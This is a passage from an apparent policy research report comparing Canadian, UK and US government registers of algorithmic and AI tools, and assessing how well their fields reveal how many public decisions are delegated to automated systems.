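At levels III and IV, the department must also build specific points for human intervention into the process and give a meaningful explanation with any decision to refuse a benefit or service. Outside experts must review any system at level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Staff need no special training at level I. They need documentation at level II, courses at level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at level IV.

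The line between levels II and III matters most for delegation, and it would matter in cases like the immigration department's triage of visa applications. A triage tool sorts applications so that simple ones can move quickly and officers can focus on the rest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in parliament, describes the department as using AI to streamline "routine, low-risk cases" for temporary work permits, passports and temporary residence. The directive covers this kind of triage if the system itself identifies which applications are complex.

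In an example with invented numbers, a visa triage tool scores 14 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 27 for impact and 32 for data. The total is 95 out of 169, or 56 percent, which puts the tool at level III, so an officer must make the final decision on every application.

Now suppose the department consults more widely, documents its privacy safeguards and improves its audit trail until it reaches 62 mitigation points. The deduction lowers the score to 80.75. If the level depends on this reduced score, as the method implies, the tool is now at 48 percent and level II, and the department may let it approve visas without an officer, even though the tool itself may not have changed. The deduction would likewise bring any raw score from about 86 to 99 down to level II.

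One argument for the deduction is that a system with good audit trails and a working appeals process is less dangerous than one without them, and departments should have some reason to build them. But the deduction also lets a department replace a human decision with better procedure. To detect that delegation, a reader would have to check the raw and mitigation scores as well as the published level.

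### Nearly a record of delegation

A published impact level shows whether the government allows a system to finish a case alone, which none of the three Dutch categories shows. If each assessment also gave the number of cases per year, a researcher could add up the cases at levels I and II to get an upper limit on how many decisions the assessed systems could lawfully make by themselves. The total for levels III and IV would be the number of decisions reserved for people.

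The directive limits how much a department may delegate to a system, but doesn't show how much it does delegate. A department may be allowed to let a level II system make decisions and still use it only to draft summaries. At level III a human must make the decision, but may do so without thinking about it. Niu's history of the Chinese court describes the same problem.

Triage creates a further difficulty because it determines how much attention each case gets. The employment department has a machine-learning model that identifies claims for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, for which a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can concentrate on the others. The Government of Canada says in the published impact assessment that this eases officers' workload and lets them prioritise cases with a significant effect on claimants or the programme.

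When the model sets a claim aside, the outcome is in effect that the benefit stays unchanged, quite possibly without an officer having looked at the claim. A rule about who makes the final decision is hard to apply here, because officers may not think of leaving a claim alone as a decision. The safeguards in the assessment include random manual spot checks. If officers check a random sample of the claims that the model set aside, they can estimate how often it was wrong. Dividing the number of claims set aside by the number due for recalculation would give a delegation share for this one task.

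### The AI Register

Unlike the directive, the register was meant to give an overview of government AI. In *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the register is meant to inform Canadians about where and how the federal government uses AI. It should also help departments plan, avoid building the same thing twice and work more efficiently. The secretariat leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers. Depending on how departments read "low-risk", this could exclude the general office assistants that many officials use every day.

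The Government of Canada describes the first edition of its AI register as a "minimum viable product", a software term for the simplest version worth showing to users, and warns that some entries are incomplete. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, inventories of personal data, and answers to parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. They tallied attributes such as each system's status and developer, then coded the descriptions by hand, using a framework that separates what an algorithm does from the office procedures and human discretion around it. They studied the register as a document and did not observe anyone using the systems.

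Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register, and a handful of them account for most of the systems. Das and colleagues found that 44 percent of the systems (roughly 180) were in development and 39 percent (roughly 160) were in production. Using the total of "over 400 AI systems" to measure how automated the Canadian government is would therefore count more systems in development than in production.

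About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, which Das and colleagues take as a sign that the government mostly uses AI internally, for efficiency. But the figure is based on who operates a system, and a system operated by staff may well affect the public. Staff use the Employment Insurance model, a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who assess whether an employer may hire a temporary foreign worker, and the border agency's Security Screening Automation, which points officers to areas of concern. These three are among the most interesting entries in the register for studying delegation, but a reader who looked only at the 86 percent figure would miss them.

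Das and colleagues sort the systems by the kind of help each gives. Many retrieve or summarise information. Some make predictions, such as a border agency model that scores the risk of low-value packages. Others recommend or direct what an official should do next, and others automate clerical tasks such as turning scanned permits into data. This is close to the information needed to answer the third of the five questions. But the register has no field for it, so the researchers had to infer it from the descriptions. They give no count for each kind and did not calculate how well different coders agreed.

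### What the entries leave out

The "silences" in the title concern the people around the systems. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many entries mention efficiency and speed but not errors. Entries for pilots often describe them openly as experiments, but those for established systems tend to sound certain even when the task is error-prone, such as verifying identity documents from images.

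Their most worrying example is a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search or SSAName3, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods by ranking possible matches across many datasets. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost no information about how officers review the matches. Readers can't tell whether a high rank is a hint that an officer is free to ignore or triggers a mandatory search, which would delegate much more to the tool.

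Some tools may be missing from the register entirely. The immigration department uses a system called Chinook to process visas and permits for visitors, students and workers. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years, yet Das and colleagues found no entry under that name, though they note that it may be listed under another. The department may also not regard Chinook as AI, in which case it would fall outside the register's scope. The directive might still apply to it, because the directive covers any technology that assists an official's judgment.

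Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and hides the decisions people might want to contest. They also argue, more broadly, that registers shape what counts as accountable. The evidence for the omissions is strong, since anyone can check the entries. The broader argument is harder to assess because officials compiled this first edition from old paperwork. Some of the omissions may come from those sources and disappear when departments fill in a proper form.

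### Far fewer assessments than systems

Canada's federal register lists 409 systems, but far fewer have completed impact assessments. Das and colleagues noticed few signs of completed assessments in the register. They also cite a finding that only 4 percent of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. They trace this finding to a separate register run by the Starling Centre at Western University. The two lists differ, so the rate may not apply to the federal register, but at 4 percent about 16 of its systems would have assessments.

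Most of this gap could be legitimate. The directive applies only to systems in use, including pilots that affect real clients, so it excludes most of the roughly 180 systems in development. Among the roughly 160 in production, a translation tool or a chatbot that points people to the right web page needs no assessment. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt, as are those of the Canada Revenue Agency, which has at least one system in the register, used to detect fraudulent transactions.

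Non-compliance may also explain some of the gap. The secretariat's 2024 proposals aimed to "increase and verify" compliance with the directive, which suggests that it was not satisfied with departments' compliance. Das and colleagues interpret the shortage of assessments as a persistent gap between formal duties and what the public can see. Their evidence supports that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because nobody has published how many registered systems fall under the directive.

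This would be easy to fix. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the Canadian law professor Scassa suggests linking each entry to its impact assessment, or at least recording whether one exists and when the department last updated it. Scassa also suggests recording whether there is human oversight and at what point in the process. Another field, giving the reason when no assessment is required, would distinguish exempt systems from those that should have been assessed but were not.

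### What the privacy reforms would make law

The directive is internal government policy. Mabkhout argues that directives, including this one, are important for guiding officials' discretion but lack truly binding legal status. Two reforms in 2026 could give privacy and AI rules a stronger legal basis, though only one of them concerns the government's own decisions.

Bill C-36, which the minister for AI tabled in June 2026, would replace a private-sector privacy law that is more than 25 years old (Government of Canada, 2026). Federal departments come under a different statute, the Privacy Act, which parliament has not substantially updated since 1983. The Treasury Board opened a review of that act on 2 April, with proposals that include mandatory privacy impact assessments and reporting of data breaches, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act* (2026).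 The website Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that the proposals would also add AI transparency and explicit duties on automated decisions to the act.

These are still proposals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) asks for comments on possible approaches, and the government has promised to report on the responses in winter 2026–27. A bill would have to come after that report.

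The white paper *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (Cofone, 2026) argues that amending individual provisions of the Privacy Act will not be enough, because AI moves decision-making authority from officials whose reasoning others can examine to systems whose designers the act does not cover. It calls for reorganising the whole act. It also warns that if parliament reforms only the private-sector law, the government will hold companies to stricter rules than its own institutions.

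A statute would improve measurement mainly by covering more institutions. The Privacy Act applies to more than 250, while the directive applies to about 97 and the register includes 42. New statutory duties on automated decisions could cover institutions that don't currently have to publish anything. But they would make delegation measurable only if institutions also had to report how many decisions they automate, and there is no obvious reason for a privacy law to require that.

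### The five questions for Canada

| Question | Published impact assessments | AI Register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which decisions does it cover? | Administrative decisions in about 97 institutions, for systems since April 2020 | AI in 42 institutions, whether or not it affects a decision |
| How many decisions are there? | Case numbers are not one of the scored areas | No field |
| What does the system do? | A description of the decision and the system behind it | Short free text on capabilities and expected results |
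| What does the human do? | The level shows whether a person must make the final decision | Main users, but little on how they use the output |
| Can anyone follow change? | A department must update the assessment when the system's scope or function changes | A status and a date, in a single edition so far |

The empty second row is the most frustrating, because departments probably have the figures. The directive requires them to document the decisions their systems make, and the secretariat advises them to review an assessment more often when service volumes are high, which requires knowing the volumes. Departments must also publish information on how effective and efficient each system is, and this could easily include a count of cases with and without the system.

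Canada does better than the Netherlands on the fourth question because a level III assessment requires a person to make the decision. However, the assessment doesn't show how often that person disagrees with the system's output.

The assessments could also help track change, since a department has to revise them whenever a system takes on a new function, but only if the old versions stay public. If a department overwrites a level III assessment with a level II one, the record would no longer show when a human decision became optional. The register runs a similar risk, because the government plans to replace the first edition with an improved one that departments will update regularly.

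The second edition is due by the end of 2026, and officials were drafting it on schedule in June. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information on data use, model training, quality assurance, accountability, success metrics, bias, privacy and security. Scassa also wants to know whether the systems are reducing backlogs, by how much, and whether they are replacing people. The commitment doesn't mention case counts or overrides, although "success metrics" might include both.

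## The UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that UK public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records on GOV.UK. Unlike the Dutch and Canadian registers, the UK register has a field for how often and on what scale an organisation uses a tool. Other fields cover what staff do with the tool's output, what training they get and how people can appeal. If public bodies filled in all these fields with figures, the register would come close to measuring delegation.

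### Six records in two and a half years

The government published the first version of the standard in November 2021, as part of a plan for more open government. Officials had asked members of the public what they wanted from it. Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* reports that people might not look up algorithms themselves, but thought specialists should be able to scrutinise the information for them. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has two tiers, a short summary in plain language for the general public and more detailed information for journalists, researchers and other public bodies.

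The template was voluntary and little used. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That leaves six from the first two and a half years.

The government made the standard mandatory for central government on 6 February 2024. Officials started with 17 bodies, nearly all ministerial departments, before moving on to the rest. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams may agree in a meeting but not send in their records straight away. In early 2025, Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reported only 47 records and criticised an "insouciance towards transparency".

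### Which tools need a record

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record if a tool has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. A tool has significant influence if it "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" the process, so a score or a triage step counts. Public effect includes effects on people of any nationality, wherever they live. The duty begins when a tool reaches its pilot stage.

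The same software can need a record for one use and not for another. Text recognition doesn't need one when it digitises old documents for an archive, but it does when a department uses it on handwritten application forms, because it may misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances.

The test also covers some work that falls outside Canada's directive, which focuses on administrative decisions. For example, a language model that summarises responses to a public consultation needs a record, even if officials read the summary and use it to decide policy. Niu worries about this kind of tool because the officials may never read the responses themselves.

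The mandate doesn't normally cover analytical models that support broad policymaking, such as a forecast of demand for a public service. It also excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings, because this involves no significant decision. A caseworker's use of Copilot to assess a claimant's file would presumably be covered, but the department could record it only if it knew about it.

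The standard defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", and it includes statistical models as well as AI. Robodebt's income averaging might have been too simple to qualify. However, the government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), advises that how a tool is used usually matters more than its complexity.

All ministerial and non-ministerial departments must comply. So must arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers, if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The mandate excludes any organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies. It also excludes local government, so it misses many of the decisions that councils make about housing and social care. Some councils publish records anyway. Camden, for example, has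 one for RentSense, a tool that identifies people falling behind on their rent. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own policies.

To decide what to withhold, officials consider how they would respond to a Freedom of Information Act request for the full record. They publish what they would release, and they remove or make less specific what they would redact. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The policy states that this last case is likely to be rare and that a vague answer is generally better than an empty field. It also warns departments against overusing the exemption for commercial secrets, on the grounds that companies selling such tools to the government should be comfortable with this much openness.

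### An invented record and a real one

The guidance illustrates the template with a fictional council that uses a tool to allocate secondary school places. The council's answers show what a department could disclose if it wanted to.

A real record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) covers a machine-learning model that assesses requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model looks for signs of fraud and refers risky requests to an employee. The table compares the council's answers with DWP's.

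| Field | School places (invented) | Universal Credit advances (published) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place in the decision process | The tool recommends a school for each child | The model refers some requests for a check |
| Human decisions and review | Staff check the allocation and can override it, and a director approves it | The employee is not told that a model made the referral |
| Frequency and scale of usage | About 3,000 decisions a year | Withheld |
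| Required training | Every officer learns to use the tool | "N/A" |
| Appeals and review | Families can appeal within two weeks | A human makes all payment decisions, and claimants can appeal |

The invented council's tool makes about 3,000 recommendations a year, one for every child starting at a new school, so the record gives both the number of cases the tool handles and the total number of cases. The council also counts how many allocations staff override, so a reader could calculate the override rate. If staff changed 60 of the 3,000, the rate would be 2 percent.

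Two other fields in the template, covering the previous process and the tool's benefits, are useful for studying delegation because they can show what work a tool took over and how much staff time it replaced. The council, for example, used to allocate places with complicated spreadsheets that depended on one employee's knowledge, and the new tool saves five full-time staff four weeks' work.

DWP withheld the frequency and scale of the model's use under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The concern is plausible, because someone planning a fraud might be encouraged to learn that the model flags few requests. But DWP could have entered a rough figure, as the exemptions policy recommends for most sensitive information.

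DWP's answer on human review describes a sensible safeguard. The employee never sees a risk score and doesn't know that a model made the referral, so they can't defer to the model. This may be why the training field reads "N/A". Still, the model helps determine which requests get the extra check.

### A million people scored, a few thousand refused

Other documents give some of the missing figures. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that new claimants received 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model profiled around one million people in a year.

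Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports a much smaller number, from a letter to MPs by Peter Schofield, DWP's top official. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk. This saved less than £5 million directly. That averages about 2,300 rejections a year, or roughly one for every 430 people profiled.

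The model's role in the benefits system can therefore look very large or very small. It assesses about a million people a year, but only a few thousand refusals follow its referrals. A delegation share would have to specify which of these it counts. The total number of requests the model referred would also help, because the 7,000 includes only those that staff rejected. Without the number that staff approved, nobody can calculate how often staff disagreed with the model.

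These numbers and the record took a long time to appear. DWP had refused many freedom of information requests about its use of automation before confirming in its accounts that it was using machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. Public Law Project, a legal charity, has also compiled its own register of automated tools in government. In March 2025, 13 months after the mandate, an MP asked when DWP would publish a record for the model. Western (2025) replied on 1 April, in *Department for Work and Pensions*, that the department was still working to "finalise the publication".

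In August 2026, IMA (2026), the watchdog that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, cited the record's publication among the assurances it had received about the model. The publication process cannot support that much reliance on the record. The officials who review records check that the language is clear and the relevant fields are complete, but according to the guidance, they do not assess the tool itself.

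### From urgent messages to mortgage calculators

DWP was more open about a tool that helps case managers deal with the messages Universal Credit claimants send through an online journal. The tool flags messages that may be urgent, which then appear in red on the case manager's dashboard. In the frequency field, DWP writes that it uses the tool every day on all the journal messages that case managers receive.

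This answer gives a share, 100 percent, which is useful even without the number of messages. The share needs careful interpretation, though, because the tool processes every message but answers none of them. It takes over part of the judgment about which claimant should get attention first. If it misses an urgent message, the claimant may wait longer, although a case manager can still read the message and see that it is urgent.

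Records from other departments cover tools with very different amounts of delegation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a tool to give people energy bill rebates under the Warm Home Discount Scheme. The Government Digital Service says the tool issues these rebates automatically, with no action needed from the recipient, so it appears to come close to a fully automated decision. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has a tool that rates garages by the risk that they are breaking the rules on MOT tests, the yearly roadworthiness checks for vehicles. Inspectors use the ratings to decide which garages to visit first, much as the Dutch health inspectorate uses NiZo. The Met Office has a record for its weather forecasting supercomputer, which makes no administrative decisions.

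The repository's search page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, has a similar mix. Of the first 50 tools listed in November 2026, about a dozen were chatbots or phone assistants, and about five looked for fraud or predicted how risky or cooperative a person or organisation would be. The list includes tools that assess the risk of people on probation reoffending and a calculator for monthly mortgage payments.

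Some entries describe tools that prepare material for a decision. One summarises referrals, with links to the evidence, for caseworkers who deal with barring cases. Another suggests wording for parts of an inspection report on a children's home. In both cases a person remains responsible, but the software shapes what that person reads or writes. The one-line descriptions don't show how much of the suggested wording inspectors change.

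*Algorithmic transparency corpus*, Tesseract Academy's independent collection of the records, includes six from the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, and five from the Money and Pensions Service, which offers financial guidance. Counting records makes the two look almost equally automated.

### A full picture of the tools officials had found

The register grew from 59 records in May 2025 to 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's collection has 136, an undated but probably later count.

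Much of this growth came from clearing a backlog. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool it had identified in its departments as of March that year. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the government met this target, and that this "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The records published to meet the target can't be evidence of automation after March 2025, because officials already knew about those tools by then.

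"Full picture" also overstates the coverage. The target left out arm's-length bodies, which run many frontline services, and any tool that departments adopted after March 2025. It covered only the tools that departments had found in their own searches, so they could meet it even if their offices overlooked tools or judged them out of scope. The civic technology charity mySociety says that not every relevant system appears in the register. The UK has no survey like the Dutch audit office's, which covered 70 public bodies, to show how many are missing.

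The register's effect on the public is also uncertain. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase people's understanding of government algorithms and their trust in how the government uses them. Its summary says the work produced "insights" for future policy but reports no findings. It describes the method as an analysis of published records, which could show whether the records are clear but not, by itself, whether anyone trusts them.

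### What ministers can count and enforce

In February 2026, the technology minister Ian Murray answered two written parliamentary questions about AI in government. The first was whether the technology department maintained, or planned to maintain, a register of AI systems across government. In his answer of 13 February, *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) pointed to the ATRS and its growing repository. This was a reasonable answer, although the register covers only some AI systems and includes many tools that aren't AI.

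The second question asked how many AI tools central government had in live use. Murray (2026), replying on 24 February, gave no number. He wrote that departments were using more and more of them, but that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". He added that work on the government's AI plan was making reporting more consistent. The register had supposedly provided a full picture two months earlier, but the minister responsible couldn't use it to count the tools in use.

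The standard is a policy with no statutory basis, so the government enforces it through its control of spending. Murray explained that before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record.

*Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires teams going through spending approval to explain how they will meet the ATRS commitment only if their request is rated high-risk or important, or needs the strictest level of approval. If a team answers "no", its request isn't automatically rejected, but the team has to explain why it can't comply.

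Spending controls also work best for large new purchases. They give the government less leverage over tools that a department already owns, tools that its own analysts build within an existing budget, and AI features that suppliers add to software the department already pays for. The last case is a particular problem for measuring delegation, because a system could take on new work without a new spending request.

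According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Gathering the information and getting approval from lawyers, managers and press officers probably takes longer, but a department that already counts its cases could add that count to its record in minutes.

### A looser law on automated decisions

While the register was growing, Parliament made it easier for organisations to automate decisions. Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation had previously given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions that included decisions another law authorised.

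The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with a more permissive rule. Organisations can now generally make such decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

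This weakens one legal reason for keeping an official involved. A department that once needed either a specific legal exception or a person to approve each case may now be able to remove the approval step and offer human review to those who ask for it. If few people ask, the number of decisions made by officials could fall sharply.

The register's fields for human review and appeals could help show whether the new safeguards are a real substitute for the official who used to decide. Under the 2023 guidance, a department had to fill in the appeals field if a tool's decisions fell under Article 22 of the old law. But a description of how to appeal doesn't show how many people do or how often they win. Departments would need to publish those figures for readers to judge the safeguards.

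### How the UK register answers the five questions

The UK register covers operational decisions and public-facing tools in central government, whatever technology they use. A researcher using it to measure delegation would have to remove tools listed only because they interact with the public, such as chatbots that direct people to a web page, and add tools used by the councils and police forces outside the mandate.

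The field for frequency and scale could supply both the number of cases a system handles and the total number of decisions, but it has no standard unit. The invented council gives decisions per year, while DWP describes its message tool as running every day on all messages, so a researcher can't add the two together. The field would be much more useful if it recorded the number of cases in the past year, the number the tool processed and the number it settled without a person.

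A system's role is easier to establish, because the template asks how the system fits into the decision process. The search page lets readers filter tools by capability, such as forecasting or computer vision, but these categories mostly describe the technology. Readers have to open a forecasting tool's record to learn whether it decides cases or only informs an official.

The UK asks for more detail about what the human does than the Netherlands does, or than Canada does in its AI Register, but it doesn't require organisations to report how often staff override the tool. The invented council includes overrides among its measures of the model's performance, but the guidance lets each organisation choose its own measures. A department could therefore complete every field without showing whether its staff ever disagree with the tool.

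The UK does best at recording change over time. When a department stops using a tool, its record stays in the register, marked "Retired", and GOV.UK archives earlier versions of records with their dates. A researcher could compare two versions of a record and find that a human check had disappeared. This depends on departments keeping their records current, and the guidance only recommends that they review them every few months. The publication date is also a poor substitute for the date a tool came into use. For example, DWP disclosed its fraud model in its accounts well before the model appeared in the register.

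## The US federal inventory of AI uses, 2023 to 2025

Each US federal agency lists its own AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, has combined these lists into a single inventory for each year from 2023 to 2025. The three inventories are therefore a good test of whether a register can show change over time. The number of entries grew from 710 to 3,611, but OMB rewrote the questions twice in the same period, and some large departments changed how they answered them.

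### A duty in law

President Trump first ordered agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, whereas the Dutch, Canadian and British registers rest on government policy. The U.S. Code provision, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), covers current and planned uses. It will lapse after five years, around the start of 2028, unless Congress renews it.

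The law exempts the Department of Defense. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. The inventory therefore omits most of the security bodies that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to watch.

The inventory also omits rule-based systems. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that now governs federal AI, excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Neither Robodebt nor Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, would qualify, but any machine-learning model counts, however simple.

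Agencies may withhold an entry from the public if the law allows it, but OMB forbids withholding one to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, listed 107 uses internally in late 2024 and published 49, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO also found AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing even from the internal list. The Small Business Administration published nothing for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

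### Matching the same system across years

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the inventory. The researchers argue that each year's inventory overwrites the last, like a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped clean and written over. Das also led the study of Canada's AI Register.

| Year | Entries | Fields | Identifiers in the public file |
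| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Yes |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | None |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | In a different format, and missing from 704 entries |

Without stable identifiers, the researchers had to work out which entries described the same use. For 2024 and 2025 they did this in three steps, always comparing entries within one agency:

1. They linked entries with the same title, using the name of the bureau to separate duplicates. They also linked pairs in which one long title began with the other. This produced 1,162 matches.
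2. They scored the remaining pairs for similarity. The title counted for 72 percent of the score, the description for 20 percent and the bureau for 8 percent. An algorithm then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.
3. The first author checked the 186 most promising pairs by hand, accepted 170 and rejected 16. One rejected pair was a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and an "Asset Assessment Tool".

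The 1,332 matched uses make up about 62 percent of the 2024 entries and 37 percent of the 2025 entries. The other 2,279 entries from 2025 may describe new systems, or old ones that an agency had renamed, merged, split or never reported before. Das and colleagues therefore do not treat them as new.

This work was largely avoidable. OMB requires agencies to give each use a unique identifier and not to reuse it, but lets them delete the identifier column from the files they publish.

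### The dropped question about human involvement

In 2024 OMB asked agencies whether the AI could, without direct human involvement, take a decision or action that might significantly affect rights or safety. Das and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the answers were "no". Agencies had to answer only for uses they had labelled as affecting rights or safety, so the figure can't be applied to the whole inventory. Some of the remaining answers may have been "other", which agencies could choose and explain, rather than "yes".

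OMB dropped this question in 2025, along with one about whether the AI significantly influenced decisions that could harm particular people or groups. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* lists further deletions, including questions about whether agencies tell people that they are dealing with AI and whether people can opt out.

The question on human involvement was the inventory's most direct question about delegation, but OMB collected only one year of answers before dropping it, so there is no trend to study. If OMB had kept the question, researchers could have looked for matched uses whose answer changed from "no" to "yes", which would suggest that a person had stopped taking part.

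Even a long series of answers would have missed some delegation, because a system can influence an outcome when a person signs the decision.

### How Social Security sorts disability claims

The Social Security Administration uses several models to sort disability claims. Das and colleagues describe one, the Quick Disability Determinations Model, which picks out claims where approval is "highly likely" and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. Staff can then decide these claims quickly. Two others, the Pre-Effectuation Review and Targeted Denial Review models, flag claims with a "high likelihood of error" for staff to examine more closely.

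An example with invented numbers shows how much this sorting can matter. Suppose an office has decided 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly, and has time to recheck 1,000. A random selection will include about 50 of the errors. If a model instead selects 1,000 claims that include 300 of the errors, staff can correct up to 300.

A person signs every correction, but the model's selection leaves 9,000 claims without a second look. The 200 claimants in that group whose decisions are wrong will have to notice the error and appeal. This is still much better than checking claims at random, and it is not improper. The risk is that the model consistently misses one kind of error, such as mistakes about a rare illness, and staff never see enough of those claims to notice.

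An official could truthfully answer "no" when asked whether such a model can act without direct human involvement. Measuring delegation would require the number of claims each model sorts and the results for claims it sends down different routes, but the inventory has no field for either. The entries for these models also have no identifier in 2024 or 2025.

### Leaving the top category

In 2024 agencies labelled their most serious uses "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. In 2025 OMB merged these labels into one, "high-impact". Under both systems, the label depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Under OMB's memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

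The label also determines what an agency has to disclose. In 2025 agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. If an agency removes the label, those answers can disappear even though the system stays the same.

Das and colleagues followed 272 matched uses that had a rights or safety label in 2024. In 2025, agencies classified 228 of them as high-impact and the other 44, or 16 percent, as not. They labeled 28 of the 44 "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. They put the remaining 16 in a new category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact because of their purpose, such as identifying criminal suspects, but that the agency has decided are not.

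Agencies have to justify putting a use in this new category, but the justifications are often generic. All 32 of the Justice Department's entries in the category used the same sentence, which mostly repeats OMB's definition. One of the 32 is the search tool LexisNexis Accurint, which the department labeled rights-impacting in 2024. The department described the tool's outputs in identical words in both years.

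The same sentence can be true of 32 similar databases, and OMB may be right that a tool for looking up records differs from one that scores people. But outsiders can't check the judgment from the entry. The Justice Department seems to have applied the test inconsistently to PATTERN, which scores the risk that someone will reoffend. PATTERN appears twice in the 2025 inventory, labeled high-impact by the Office of Justice Programs but not by the Bureau of Prisons.

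Part of the difficulty is that whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends on whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this can be very hard to tell, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. FedScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security used the existing test to rule that ELITE, a Palantir tool, was not high-impact because it only outputs standardised addresses. But the tool still affects whom officers find if they use those addresses to choose where to go.

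Agencies also have a reason to downgrade their systems, as the Netherlands Court of Audit found of Dutch organisations. By 3 April 2026, they had to bring deployed high-impact uses up to minimum safety standards, obtain a waiver or stop using them. In *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy relabelled two Copilot products at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them. That change may well have been a correction. The high-impact share of the inventory was about 12 percent in 2025, compared with 16 percent under the old labels, but it does not reliably show whether risky uses are becoming rarer.

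### Answers that appear and disappear

Das and colleagues compared only uses for which agencies had to answer the same question in both years, to separate changes in the answers from changes in the questions. Much of the change still came from two departments. For 548 matched uses, agencies had to report in both years whether the system had a security authorisation. Agencies gave answers for 110 uses that had been blank, 105 of them at the Justice Department, and no longer gave answers for 89 uses, 84 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Answers about personal data followed nearly the same pattern.

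In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In 2025 it left those fields blank, though nothing in the inventory suggests that the score had changed.

Some blanks may have been late answers. FedScoop reports that by April 2026 the department had filled in the risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. OMB's combined file did not show whether the department intended to fill in a blank later.

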